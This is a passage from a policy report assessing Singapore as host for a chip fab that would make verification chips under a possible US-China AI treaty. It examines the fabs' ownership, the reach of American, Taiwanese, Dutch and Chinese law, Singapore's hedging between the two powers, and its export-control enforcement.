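Vanguard holds 60 per cent of VSMC and NXP 40 per cent. When they formed the venture in 2024, TSMC owned about 28 per cent of Vanguard, and Taiwan's National Development Fund, a state investment fund, owned about 17 per cent. TSMC therefore had an indirect interest of about 17 per cent (0.28 × 0.60) in the Singapore fab, and the fund about 10 per cent. The fund also owned around 6 per cent of TSMC. TSMC's and the fund's stakes are all minority holdings and may have changed since. But the two were the largest shareholders in Vanguard, which controls VSMC, so they probably have more influence over the fab than the percentages suggest.

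TSMC's technology gives it more influence over the fab than its shares do. Singapore minister Tan See Leng said at the groundbreaking ceremony that Vanguard would develop new technologies for the fab with TSMC's support, and that much of the output would go to NXP's customers (Tan, 2024, *GOH Address by 2M Tan See Leng*). As licensor, TSMC could probably keep treaty inspectors away from parts of the line even if both owners wanted to admit them.

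Several governments had to approve the venture. In NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024* (2024), Vanguard's chairman thanked the authorities of Taiwan, Singapore and unnamed "other countries". Taiwan reviews large foreign investments by its companies. The unnamed countries may have been those whose competition authorities had to clear the deal. China may have been one of them, because its authority reviews many joint ventures between companies with large Chinese sales.

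### How Singapore came to own no major foundry

Singapore used to have its own foundry. The state-owned group Singapore Technologies founded Chartered Semiconductor with American partners in 1987. Chartered sold shares to the public in 1999, but the state investment company Temasek kept a majority. Over the next decade Chartered made heavy losses in several years and had to keep buying new generations of machines to compete with the much larger TSMC.

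In September 2009 an Abu Dhabi state fund offered about US$1.8 billion for Chartered's shares and took on its debts. The fund had just set up GlobalFoundries with the American processor company AMD, using AMD's factories. The fund combined the two businesses and later became part of Mubadala, which Morningstar's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Inc* still lists as the controlling shareholder. Chartered's 300 mm fab in Singapore now belongs to GlobalFoundries.

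Foreign companies have bought other parts of the industry too. EDB's investment arm helped finance the company that built Fab 12i, and UMC later bought out its stake. In November 2025 GlobalFoundries paid US$453 million for Advanced Micro Foundry, a silicon photonics manufacturer that grew out of A*STAR's Institute of Microelectronics. Singapore has mostly preferred to attract foreign chipmakers with land, loans and skilled workers, which has given it a large chip industry without the cost of owning it.

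Chinese buyers have acquired two of Singapore's chip packaging companies. Temasek sold its controlling stake in STATS ChipPAC to the Chinese company JCET in 2015, and the Beijing investment firm Wise Road Capital bought UTAC in 2020. Having GlobalFoundries make a chip and STATS ChipPAC package it would not replace mutual verification. Beijing distrusts the first company, Washington distrusts the second, and each would have an opportunity to alter the chip.

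### What American law can reach

American export controls apply to goods that leave the United States and to foreign goods with enough controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods with no American parts. Under the version for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, a foundry needs an American licence if it used certain American software, technology or machines to make a chip and knows that the chip is for Huawei. Singapore's fabs almost certainly use American machines, so the rule can apply to all of them, whoever owns them.

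US export controls can stop a foreign fab from supplying a Chinese company. After Washington extended its foreign direct product rule in May 2020, TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei, and it stopped deliveries in September. A verification chip made in Singapore for a Huawei data centre would probably need a US licence too. Unless the United States granted a general exemption in advance, it could hold up China's side of the treaty by delaying licences.

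Washington can also restrict the supply of machines, spare parts and software. In 2025 it withdrew TSMC's standing permission to bring American equipment into its Nanjing fab, and later replaced it with an annual licence. Singapore has faced nothing comparable, but its fabs need regular deliveries and service from the same suppliers. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so Chinese inspectors in a Singapore fab might need American permission to see some equipment settings.

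The US government can prosecute foreign companies. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron, in a case involving a Chinese state-backed company, and paid a US$60 million fine. UMC had strong reasons to settle because it has American customers and is listed in New York.

All these powers either stop a company from doing something or punish it afterwards. Export law does not let Washington order GlobalFoundries to put a hardware Trojan in a chip. Beijing would worry more about secret cooperation, for which there is a good precedent. Switzerland's neutrality did not protect the customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had weakened its products so that they could read customers'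 messages.

### The penalty on GlobalFoundries

On 1 November 2024 the US Commerce Department fined GlobalFoundries US$500,000 for sending 74 shipments of wafers, worth about US$17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor in China. SJ Semiconductor was an affiliate of SMIC, China's largest foundry. The department had put both companies on its Entity List in December 2020, so American suppliers needed a licence to ship to them. GlobalFoundries sent the wafers without one between February 2021 and October 2022.

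The violation resulted from a data-entry error. A GlobalFoundries customer had chosen SJ Semiconductor to process its wafers after manufacture, but GlobalFoundries had not recorded SJ Semiconductor as a party to the transactions, so its screening system did not flag the shipments. GlobalFoundries reported the violation itself and cooperated with the investigation. The fine was about 3 per cent of the wafers' value, though the law allowed up to twice their value.

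GlobalFoundries says in its annual report that an export-regulations breach, most likely this one, also put it in default under some of its debt agreements. The lenders could have demanded early repayment, but they waived the defaults. A foundry therefore has financial reasons to be cautious about any shipment to China, even one that a treaty allows, unless the legal position is very clear.

The fine was against two American subsidiaries, and the case did not involve the Singapore fab. Entity List restrictions would have applied to the same wafers shipped from Singapore only if the wafers contained enough American content or came under a foreign direct product rule. The Huawei version of that rule did not cover SJ Semiconductor at the time, so American law might well have allowed the shipments. Manufacturing in Singapore somewhat limits American control, but Washington can widen the rule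 whenever it likes, as it did for Huawei.

The case also shows how easily a large foundry can lose track of where its products go. For about 20 months, this foundry's ordinary controls missed a recipient whose name was on a public list, which is another reason for treaty inspectors to track the wafers themselves.

### Taiwanese and Dutch controls

Taiwan's government can influence both UMC and Vanguard. It reviews their large investments abroad, with tighter rules for mainland China, and controls exports of sensitive goods and technology. Its list of core technologies, which has the strictest secrecy protection, covers chip manufacturing only at 14 nm and below, so it excludes everything the Singapore fabs make. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list. That measure governs exports from Taiwan, so it would affect masks or design files sent from Hsinchu more directly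 than finished chips leaving Singapore.

UMC has already been in trouble under the investment rules. In 2006 Taiwanese prosecutors charged its chairman and vice-chairman over the help UMC gave HeJian, a chipmaker in the Chinese city of Suzhou. Both men resigned, and the courts later acquitted them. UMC now owns HeJian, with the Taiwanese government's approval. UMC's managers would probably want written permission from Taipei before letting Chinese officials into Fab 12i.

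Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty that gave Taiwan's government a formal right of approval. Singapore could instead get Taiwan's permission privately, as part of its dealings with UMC or Vanguard, but Taipei could then withdraw it without breaking any promise to the treaty parties.

Dutch law reaches VSMC only through NXP, which has a minority stake. But the Dutch government has been forceful with companies based in the Netherlands. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a former NXP division with a Chinese owner. Similar action against NXP could affect how it votes, invests and places orders at VSMC, but Vanguard's majority stake would keep the fab under Taiwanese control.

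### China's hold on the same companies

China responded to the Dutch move within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong. Carmakers around the world ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Beijing had no legal authority over the company's Dutch headquarters, but it controlled a factory that the company could not quickly replace.

UMC is exposed to similar pressure because it has fabs in Xiamen and Suzhou. The Xiamen fab runs processes close to those at Fab 12i, so some of its engineers would know a lot about how the treaty chips are made. That knowledge could help Chinese inspectors recognise something wrong. American officials would worry that it could also help Chinese intelligence design a Trojan.

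China also has influence through its merger reviews. In 2018 the American chip designer Qualcomm abandoned a US$44 billion purchase of NXP because Chinese approval did not arrive in time. A merger of GlobalFoundries and UMC would probably need the same approval, as both have substantial Chinese business. Beijing could use that review to stop the United States from gaining more control over Singapore's fabs through acquisitions.

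China's leverage through customers' orders may weaken. GlobalFoundries does a material amount of direct business in China but expects Chinese buyers to prefer domestic suppliers as the country builds more mature-node fabs. If it had less Chinese business to lose, the company would have less reason to resist an American demand that harmed China.

### Which owners each side would refuse

Beijing would probably find GlobalFoundries the hardest to accept. The US government is a shareholder and a major source of money, and the company has its managers in New York and makes chips for the American military. Abu Dhabi's majority stake does little to offset this, because Abu Dhabi needs American licences to import AI chips for its own data centres. These ties will also last, since Dina reports that GlobalFoundries will operate two new fabs in New York for the US government and Japanese investors and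 earn fees for at least 20 years.

VSMC would be a little easier for Beijing to accept, but its technology comes from TSMC, which has already cut off Huawei on American orders, and Taiwan's government has an indirect stake in it. More outside parties could block a production line for treaty chips at VSMC than at either of the other two: TSMC as licensor, NXP as a partner with a claim on the capacity, and Taipei as a regulator. Having more parties involved does not protect against tampering, since any one of them with access to the line could do it.

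Of the three, Washington would probably object most to UMC, because of its mainland fabs and the Micron case. A Chinese-owned packaging company would worry American officials far more, since it would handle every finished chip. But UMC may be the company both sides could most easily tolerate. Washington can punish it through American tools, courts and customers, and Beijing can do so through UMC's plants in China. Exposure to both governments would deter UMC from open favouritism, but would do less to prevent a secret operation, which its senior managers might not know about.

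Using two of the companies might reassure the parties more than using one, but the companies are not fully independent of each other. Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) reports a five-year agreement for GlobalFoundries to provide American production capacity to TSMC. TSMC, which is VSMC's licensor, is therefore also a GlobalFoundries customer.

### What a Singapore-owned operator would change

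A new Singaporean-owned operator would solve part of the problem. Foreign shareholders could not appoint its managers, and Taiwan and the Netherlands would have no authority over it through a parent company. It would also have no plants in mainland China that Beijing could close, and no Pentagon contracts, which are Beijing's strongest objection to GlobalFoundries.

The operator would depend on American machines and software, so the foreign direct product rule would still apply. It would probably also have to license a 40 nm or 28 nm manufacturing process from UMC, GlobalFoundries or TSMC, whose engineers would help install it and would know its weak points. Chartered, although state-owned, relied on IBM for its more advanced processes. GlobalFoundries notes that it may need government approval even to move some technologies between its own sites.

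Money would be a smaller obstacle than it was for Chartered, because a treaty line would not have to compete with TSMC and the parties could pay for it as a security expense. But the operator would have few other customers, so its survival would depend on payments from the two governments it was supposed to be independent of. If Singapore's government covered the losses instead, it would be the fab's owner, lender and regulator. Both rivals would then have to trust Singapore much more than if a foreign company ran the fab.

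## How even-handed Singapore has been between the United States and China

Singapore works with both powers, but it is closer to the United States in defence and technology. It lets American forces use its bases, and in December 2025 it signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI and chip supply chains. China is Singapore's largest trading partner, and the two have been on good terms for most of the past three decades. A treaty host can be closer to one side than the other, but Beijing would have to believe that Singapore would not secretly help Washington corrupt the chips. Singapore's record gives Beijing grounds for both confidence and doubt.

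### Hedging, neutrality and alliance

Most scholars describe Singapore's policy as hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers without fully aligning with either. A hedging state does not promise to help defend either power, as an ally would. It also does not promise to stay out of other countries' wars and keep both sides from using its territory to fight them, as a legally neutral state would. It can therefore receive one power's warships and hold exercises with the other's navy.

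Singapore's ministers usually say that they choose principles rather than sides, and the government does not claim to be neutral. In January 2024 it congratulated William Lai on winning Taiwan's presidential election, and China protested. When a member of parliament asked about the protests, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, replied that Singapore's policy was not "predicated on maintaining diplomatic neutrality" (Mothership, 2024).

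In an influential 2008 account, the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik argued that Malaysia and Singapore were hedging, because China's rise was a risk rather than an immediate threat. Hedging differed from the two main responses to a rising power that international relations theorists had described for small states: balancing, which means arming or forming alliances against it, and bandwagoning, which means joining it. Malaysia and Singapore traded with China, drew it into regional institutions and cooperated with it on selected issues. They also strengthened their own defences in case relations went wrong, and tried to stop any one power from dominating the region. In Kuik's account, these policies deliberately work against each other, so that an outcome that is bad for one is good for another.

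Jun Yan Chang objects in *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* that this definition covers almost everything a state might do short of a full alliance or open hostility. Scholars have described nearly every country in the Asia-Pacific except North Korea as hedging, including American allies such as Japan. If no evidence could show that a state was not hedging, calling Singapore a hedger does little to predict how it would behave as a treaty host.

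Chang proposes a stricter test with three parts. A government must describe the danger as a long-term risk rather than a specific threat, adopt policies that reduce the risk, and avoid obviously favouring one power. It must pass the test separately in military, political and economic affairs, so close trade with China cannot make up for a close military relationship with the United States. Chang concludes that Singapore passes in all three areas.

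The military result is the least convincing. Chang accepts that Singapore's defence ties with the United States are stronger than those with China but attributes the difference to experience and familiarity. Jürgen Haacke, another scholar of hedging, looked at much the same evidence and concluded that Singapore was balancing against China. Chang also chose Singapore because it was a likely case of hedging, so the test was fairly easy to pass. The requirement to look at each area separately is still useful here, because a treaty fab belongs mostly to security and technology, where trade figures are little guide to Singapore's loyalties.

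### The domestic reasons for hedging

Singapore, a small trading state, has obvious reasons not to choose between its two most important partners. *The Domestic Determinants of Hedging in Singapore's Foreign Policy* (Terence Lee, 2024) argues that avoiding the choice also helps the People's Action Party stay in power, which it has held since independence in 1965. Good relations with both powers bring investment and security, for which voters reward the government. Friendship with China also pleases Chinese-Singaporean companies and Chinese-educated voters, whom the party had neglected until it lost seats in the 1984 and 1991 elections. At other times the government gains support by standing up to a larger country, because voters see it as defending the nation.

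Terence Lee's main evidence is that ministers often assert Singapore's independence to domestic audiences, at constituency dinners, clan association receptions and the prime minister's annual National Day Rally. This shows that the party uses foreign policy in domestic politics, but a government concerned only with national survival might make the same decisions and explain them to the same audiences. Lee also concedes that foreign affairs play little part in election campaigns.

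If the argument is right, the government would have less political reason to refuse a secret request to let someone alter a treaty fab's chip than to publicly reject a demand from Washington or Beijing, because only the public rejection could win it support at home.

### American forces in Singapore

In the late 1980s the United States risked losing its bases in the Philippines and needed other places in the region to repair ships and land aircraft. Singapore offered its facilities, and the two governments signed a memorandum in 1990. They renewed it in September 2019, extending American access to 2035. Singapore has also agreed to receive up to four American coastal warships at a time, and since 2015 it has hosted P-8 surveillance aircraft.

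Singapore has several times refused closer military ties with the United States. In 2003 it declined to become a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes it easier to buy American weapons, because it did not want to antagonise China or its Muslim-majority neighbours. It insists that American ships may visit but not be based there. In 2020 the US Navy secretary called for a new fleet that might have its headquarters in Singapore, and Singapore's defence ministry quickly dismissed the idea as speculation.

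The American presence evidently did not deter China from closer defence ties with Singapore. Within weeks of the 2019 renewal, China and Singapore upgraded their own defence agreement to include larger exercises, shared logistics and regular meetings between defence ministers.

Singapore's defence relationship with the United States is much deeper than its relationship with China. Singapore buys American fighter aircraft, including the F-35B, and sends more than 1,000 military personnel to the United States each year for training and exercises. *Threading the Needle* (Liow, 2026) quotes Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, listing base access, logistical support and intelligence sharing among the benefits of the partnership. The intelligence sharing would probably worry a Chinese negotiator more than the American warships, because it means that the American and Singaporean secret services already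 have working channels.

### The 2016 ruling and the Terrex seizure

In July 2016 an international tribunal in The Hague ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines. China rejected the ruling and wanted other Asian governments to stay quiet about it. Singapore has no claim in those waters, but it was then coordinating relations between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong defended international rules at that year's National Day Rally because he thought small countries needed them to survive. He also said Singapore's position differed from those of China, the Philippines and the United States.

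This support for the law did not extend to American naval operations. When an interviewer asked in 2015 whether Singapore endorsed US patrols challenging China's claims, Lee Hsien Loong said he understood both the American reasons for them and the Chinese objections. Chang reports that Singapore did not change this position after the ruling.

Relations with China deteriorated anyway. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Singapore of promoting the ruling at a summit of non-aligned countries, and Singapore's ambassador publicly denied it. In November, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Terrex armoured vehicles from a commercial ship. The vehicles belonged to Singapore's army and were returning from an exercise in Taiwan.

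Singapore has trained soldiers in Taiwan since 1975 because it has little land for large exercises. China dislikes the arrangement and has reportedly offered the island of Hainan instead. When Singapore established diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1990, it made clear that its ties with Taiwan would continue. Some retired Chinese officers later told Liow that Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping, the two countries' leaders in the 1980s, might have had an understanding about this, but that neither was still in power. Because an informal understanding could lapse this way, a treaty host would need its permissions in writing.

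After the seizure, China's foreign ministry called on Singapore to respect the "one China" principle. Singapore demanded the vehicles back, arguing that they were state property and therefore immune from seizure. Hong Kong released them about two months later, and the training in Taiwan continued. Lee Hsien Loong also did not attend China's main Belt and Road summit in May 2017, reportedly because he was not invited, but he made an official visit to Beijing that September.

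Many observers saw the seizure as punishment for the training, for Singapore's stance on the ruling, or for both. Chang points out that no direct evidence connects Beijing to it. A Hong Kong court later convicted the shipping company and the ship's captain of carrying the vehicles without the required licence, so customs officers had a legal reason to act, though the decision to hold the vehicles for so long may still have been political. Singapore lost the use of nine vehicles for two months and had an uncomfortable year with its largest trading partner, but it did not give up the training or change its view of the law.

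### Huawei and the 5G contracts

Around 2019 Washington urged other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that the company's equipment could expose communications to Chinese intelligence. Singapore never banned Huawei. Its telecoms operators were free to choose their suppliers, and in 2020 they gave the contracts for the main networks to Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

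Liow does not think security concerns explain the choice. American export controls might have stopped Huawei from getting parts, and a network built around its equipment could then have failed. Huawei still supplies other network elements and cloud technology in Singapore. The outcome suited the United States without forcing Singapore's government to insult China, and neither side punished Singapore much for it.

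A sceptic might say the government found a quiet way to give Washington what it wanted. The commercial explanation is also plausible, because Huawei was losing access to chips that year. In either case, American law changed what companies in Singapore bought, even though Singapore had not agreed to any restriction.

### Sanctions on Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution against the invasion. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions and wanted other countries to join them. Singapore normally imposes only sanctions that the Security Council has approved, but in March it introduced its own. It banned exports to Russia of military goods and of many electronics, computers and telecommunications products. It also prohibited its financial institutions from dealing with several Russian banks or helping the Russian government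 raise money.

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian state to impose sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. It had last taken comparable action without Security Council approval after Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan explained that a small country could not accept the idea that a larger neighbour might simply take its territory. Russia put Singapore on its list of "unfriendly" countries, but the two countries traded little, so the economic cost was low.

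China opposes sanctions that the Security Council has not approved, and it did not join these. As Terence Lee recounts, the prime minister defended the policy in Mandarin at the 2022 National Day Rally and warned of hostile foreign influence on social media, without naming China. He evidently thought some Chinese-speaking Singaporeans needed persuading.

The sanctions suggest that Singapore would act against a major power over a serious breach of international law. They are weaker evidence of even-handedness, because Singapore was siding with the United States in the dispute and put little of its own trade at risk.

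### What Singapore signed in Pax Silica

A senior official from Singapore attended the first Pax Silica summit on 12 December 2025 at Washington's invitation. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the declaration there. The US State Department describes the project as building an economic security consensus among allies and trusted partners (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*).

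The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long and does not mention China. Its signatories intend to work together across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and respond to overcapacity and dumping, which are complaints that Washington and its allies often make about Chinese industry. Almost all of the text states what the signatories believe, encourage or seek. It creates no organisation, sets no timetable and contains no penalty for inaction.

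The declaration's signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". This could matter a great deal to a treaty fab in Singapore, because a Chinese inspector inside it would have access to sensitive technology. The United States would presumably have agreed to that access in the treaty, so it could hardly call it undue at first. But a later American administration, or another signatory whose companies supply the fab's machines, might call it undue and cite the declaration, although the declaration would give them no legal power to stop the inspections.

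Singapore's government has played down the commitment. Two days after the summit, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) called the declaration non-binding and emphasised investment opportunities. A member of parliament asked in January what Singapore was contributing and which companies were involved. MDDI (2026) named no contributions or companies, and said taking part fitted Singapore's practice of cooperating with other countries for mutual benefit.

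Singapore appeals to Washington because it has reliable regulators, good logistics and about a tenth of the world's chip production. Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, called the country a "trusted node" for AI supply chains in Ang (2025), *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*. Another academic in the article expects Singapore to get a voice in joint ventures and some protection against supply shocks in return. The Philippines has since joined Pax Silica, so Singapore is no longer the only member from the region.

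### The follow-up in 2026

By late June, the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, and further additions that week were due to bring it to 24 members, according to Sputnik's *專家：中國要高度警惕美國主導的“硅和平”倡議* (2026). China was also building its own group. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

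In August Reuters reported on a draft American letter that urged governments to choose between the United States and China. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the letter as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription. Countries that joined China's rival framework would probably lose their place in the American coalition. These terms were very different from the voluntary cooperation that Singapore's ministry had described in January.

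Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO. In a parliamentary answer on 9 September, MDDI (2026) said that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China. The minister thought it unhelpful to compare initiatives one by one, and pointed out that Singapore holds a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China.

Singapore took another step towards Washington in November, when it was one of only ten countries to sign the San Francisco Declaration, a follow-up to Pax Silica, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

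The new declaration covers more of what a treaty fab would depend on. According to Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), it covers the components, materials, knowledge and production methods in the AI supply chain, as well as ports and logistics networks. The State Department plans joint working groups, including one on security. If Singapore's officials sit in that group with Americans while also supervising Chinese inspectors at the fab, Beijing will want to know what the group discusses.

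### How Beijing reacted

China has criticised Pax Silica without singling out Singapore. After the San Francisco signing, its foreign ministry repeated that nobody should form exclusive blocs in AI. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the group of turning supply chains into tools of strategic competition and expressed doubt that the signatories' principles would have much effect. A foreign ministry spokesman had said in response to the American draft letter that each country was entitled to choose its own partners.

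Chinese commentators have been harsher. In a June interview with Sputnik, Zhou Chengyang called Pax Silica a tool for shutting China out and feared that its members might adopt common export controls. He wanted China to keep restrictions on critical minerals ready as a countermeasure and to exploit disagreements inside the group. Ding Chun of Fudan University told *Global Times* that membership could expose European companies to more American control over chips and AI equipment (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). The same argument applies to Singapore's fabs. Sputnik and *Global Times* are Russian and Chinese state outlets, so these views may be closer to official thinking than to the full range of Chinese opinion.

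China's official relations with Singapore did not visibly suffer. In May 2026 Balakrishnan went to Beijing, where his counterpart Wang Yi spoke of the partnership's strong momentum, according to *Wang Yi Holds Talks with Singaporean Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The account from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) was just as warm. But the visit came before the November signing, and diplomatic communiqués are almost always polite.

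China's reaction to a project in Panama may be a better guide to how it would see a verification facility. The United States has been testing a platform there that checks the origin, custody and compliance status of cargo for AI infrastructure and chips. When a journalist asked about it in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised exclusive groupings and geopolitical calculations (Xinhua, *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development*, 2026). Unlike with the American platform, China would help to design and run a treaty fab, but it would probably still be suspicious of any verification site that looked like an extension of Pax Silica.

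### A meeting place and a business base

Both powers and their partners have repeatedly chosen Singapore for difficult meetings. Semi-official negotiators from China and Taiwan held their first high-level talks there in 1993. In November 2015 Xi Jinping met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, in Singapore. It was the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. China accepted the venue even though Singapore's army was still training in Taiwan.

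Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018. The United States and North Korea both had embassies there, and Kim could make the trip on a borrowed Chinese aircraft. Singapore provided the security and spent about S$16 million on the event. American and Chinese defence officials also meet regularly at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in the city.

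AI companies from both countries have also been moving into Singapore. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed S$300 million and opened an applied AI laboratory, its first outside the United States. Google DeepMind also has a laboratory there, while Tencent and Alibaba have been hiring AI researchers at high salaries. Some Chinese firms need a Singapore office because their researchers in China have to tell the government before they travel abroad.

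Moving to Singapore gave one of these companies little protection from Beijing. Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, moved its headquarters there in mid-2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to the American company Meta for US$2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus still had operations in China, so Beijing had a way to enforce the order. Beijing has the same leverage over UMC, which has fabs in mainland China.

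China and Singapore also continue to expand their official cooperation. At the 21st meeting of their main bilateral council, in Chongqing, they announced 27 agreements, according to Singapore's Prime Minister's Office. They agreed, for example, to appoint a second bank in Singapore to clear payments in Chinese currency. The agreements mostly concern trade, finance and food, areas where China risks little by working with a security partner of the United States.

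### Principle or partnership

Singapore's leaders say their country judges each issue on its merits, and their best evidence is that it has annoyed both powers. Singapore condemned the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 and disagrees with Washington about Israeli settlements in the West Bank. It expelled an American diplomat in 1988 for allegedly cultivating opposition politicians, and in 2017 it revoked the residence permit of Huang Jing, a Chinese-American academic whom it accused of working as a foreign agent of influence. It supported the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea when silence would have been easier. *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) still names freedom of navigation there as a national interest.

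On a less flattering view, Singapore is a security partner of the United States that does as much business with China as it can. Tim Huxley, a specialist on Singapore's armed forces, has called its relationship with the United States a "quasi-alliance". Singapore also supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched without clear Security Council approval, and that support is hard to reconcile with the principled account. Liow explains that the government wanted to show its commitment to a friend and thought the United States could not be allowed to fail in its war on terror. This was a judgement about Singapore's interests, unlike the legal argument that ministers made about Ukraine.

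The second view explains the military and technological decisions better. Singapore has turned down some American offers, but it has no base agreement with China comparable to its American one, and it has not joined a Chinese counterpart to Pax Silica. The principled account better predicts how Singapore responds when a larger country breaks a rule that small states rely on, although Iraq was an exception. A negotiator should therefore expect Singapore to lean towards Washington but occasionally refuse its requests.

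Singapore might be even-handed enough for a treaty host. The United States would have little reason to object, and China has tolerated this imbalance since 1990. But China has never had to trust Singapore with equipment inside its own data centres.

### Which cases resemble a treaty fab

The summits are the least useful comparison for a treaty fab, although they are the most famous evidence of trust in Singapore. A summit lasts a day or two, each delegation brings its own guards and communications, and both sides have already decided to talk. A treaty fab would have to operate for years, including periods when the two governments were barely speaking. The offices of AI companies are only a slightly better comparison, because a company that loses confidence in Singapore can close its office, while the treaty parties could not easily recall millions of chips.

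American access to Singapore's bases is a closer precedent in some respects. Singapore has hosted this sensitive foreign presence for decades under a written agreement, set limits on it, and renewed the agreement without a public quarrel. But Chinese inspectors would need a similar permanent presence, and Singapore has no experience of hosting one from China.

The Terrex case resembles the chips' journey from the fab to a data centre. Singapore handed state property to a commercial carrier, which took it through a port outside Singapore's control, and Singapore needed two months of diplomatic protests to get it back. Chips for American data centres should therefore avoid Chinese ports, and chips for China should avoid American ones. If either government held a shipment for two months, the other would have to assume that someone had opened the boxes, even if the seals looked intact.

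Singapore's stance on the 2016 South China Sea ruling and its sanctions on Russia suggest how it might respond if inspectors caught one of the parties tampering. A host that wanted to avoid trouble might keep quiet. Singapore has publicly said that a great power was in the wrong, although more readily when Washington agreed.

The greatest danger for a treaty fab is a secret request, and none of these cases involved one. The nearest precedent is an allegation from 2013, when Australian newspapers, citing documents leaked by the American contractor Edward Snowden, reported that Singapore had helped American and Australian intelligence agencies tap undersea communications cables. Malaysia summoned Singapore's envoy to explain. Singapore's government said it had no interest in harming its partners or friends, but the full facts never became public. Tapping a cable that lands on one's own territory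 is similar to letting a friendly agency into a fab, so China's negotiators would surely raise the allegation.

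## How Singapore enforces export controls

Singapore has its own export-control law, and its police have pursued companies suspected of lying to obtain restricted American AI chips. Since February 2025, prosecutors have charged five people and six companies over servers that probably contained such chips. The charges are mostly for fraud and money laundering, because Singapore does not directly enforce American export controls. The police began investigating only after an anonymous tip, about 15 months after the alleged fraud started. A treaty fab would have to detect a missing or altered chip much sooner.

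### The Strategic Goods (Control) Act

Singapore's main export control law is the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002), which took effect on 1 January 2003. Strategic goods are weapons and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. The Act applies to exports, to goods that only pass through Singapore, and to brokers who arrange deals. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* also describes a catch-all clause that covers anything likely to help someone make weapons of mass destruction, even if the item is not on the control list.

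Singapore's control list follows those of four international groups, though it belongs to none of them. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the other three cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore would enforce "the multilateral agreed-upon export control regimes" (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). The United States belongs to all four groups, but China belongs only to the nuclear one. China therefore had no say in the Wassenaar list, which contains the controls on encryption.

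A first offender faces up to two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is higher, according to Singapore Customs' *What are the penalties for offences under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act?*. The maximum fine for a repeat offender is S$200,000 or four times the value. Customs can also settle a case without a trial for up to S$10,000 per offence.

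These fines would be small for a treaty chip, which is cheap to make but could do great damage in the wrong hands. At UMC's average price of about US$1,930 a wafer, a box of 25 wafers is worth US$48,000 and holds about 54,000 working signing processors. If a court valued the box at that price, a first offender who smuggled it out would be fined at most about S$190,000, or S$3.50 a chip. The prison term would be a stronger deterrent, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

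Singapore has enforced the Act. Singapore Customs describes a freight company that was fined in court for declaring controlled military connectors as ordinary ones. Two people went to prison for brokering arms to Syria, one for 9 months and the other for 18. Another company paid a settlement for arranging to move old ammunition from one foreign country to another without registering as a broker.

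### Controls imposed by one country

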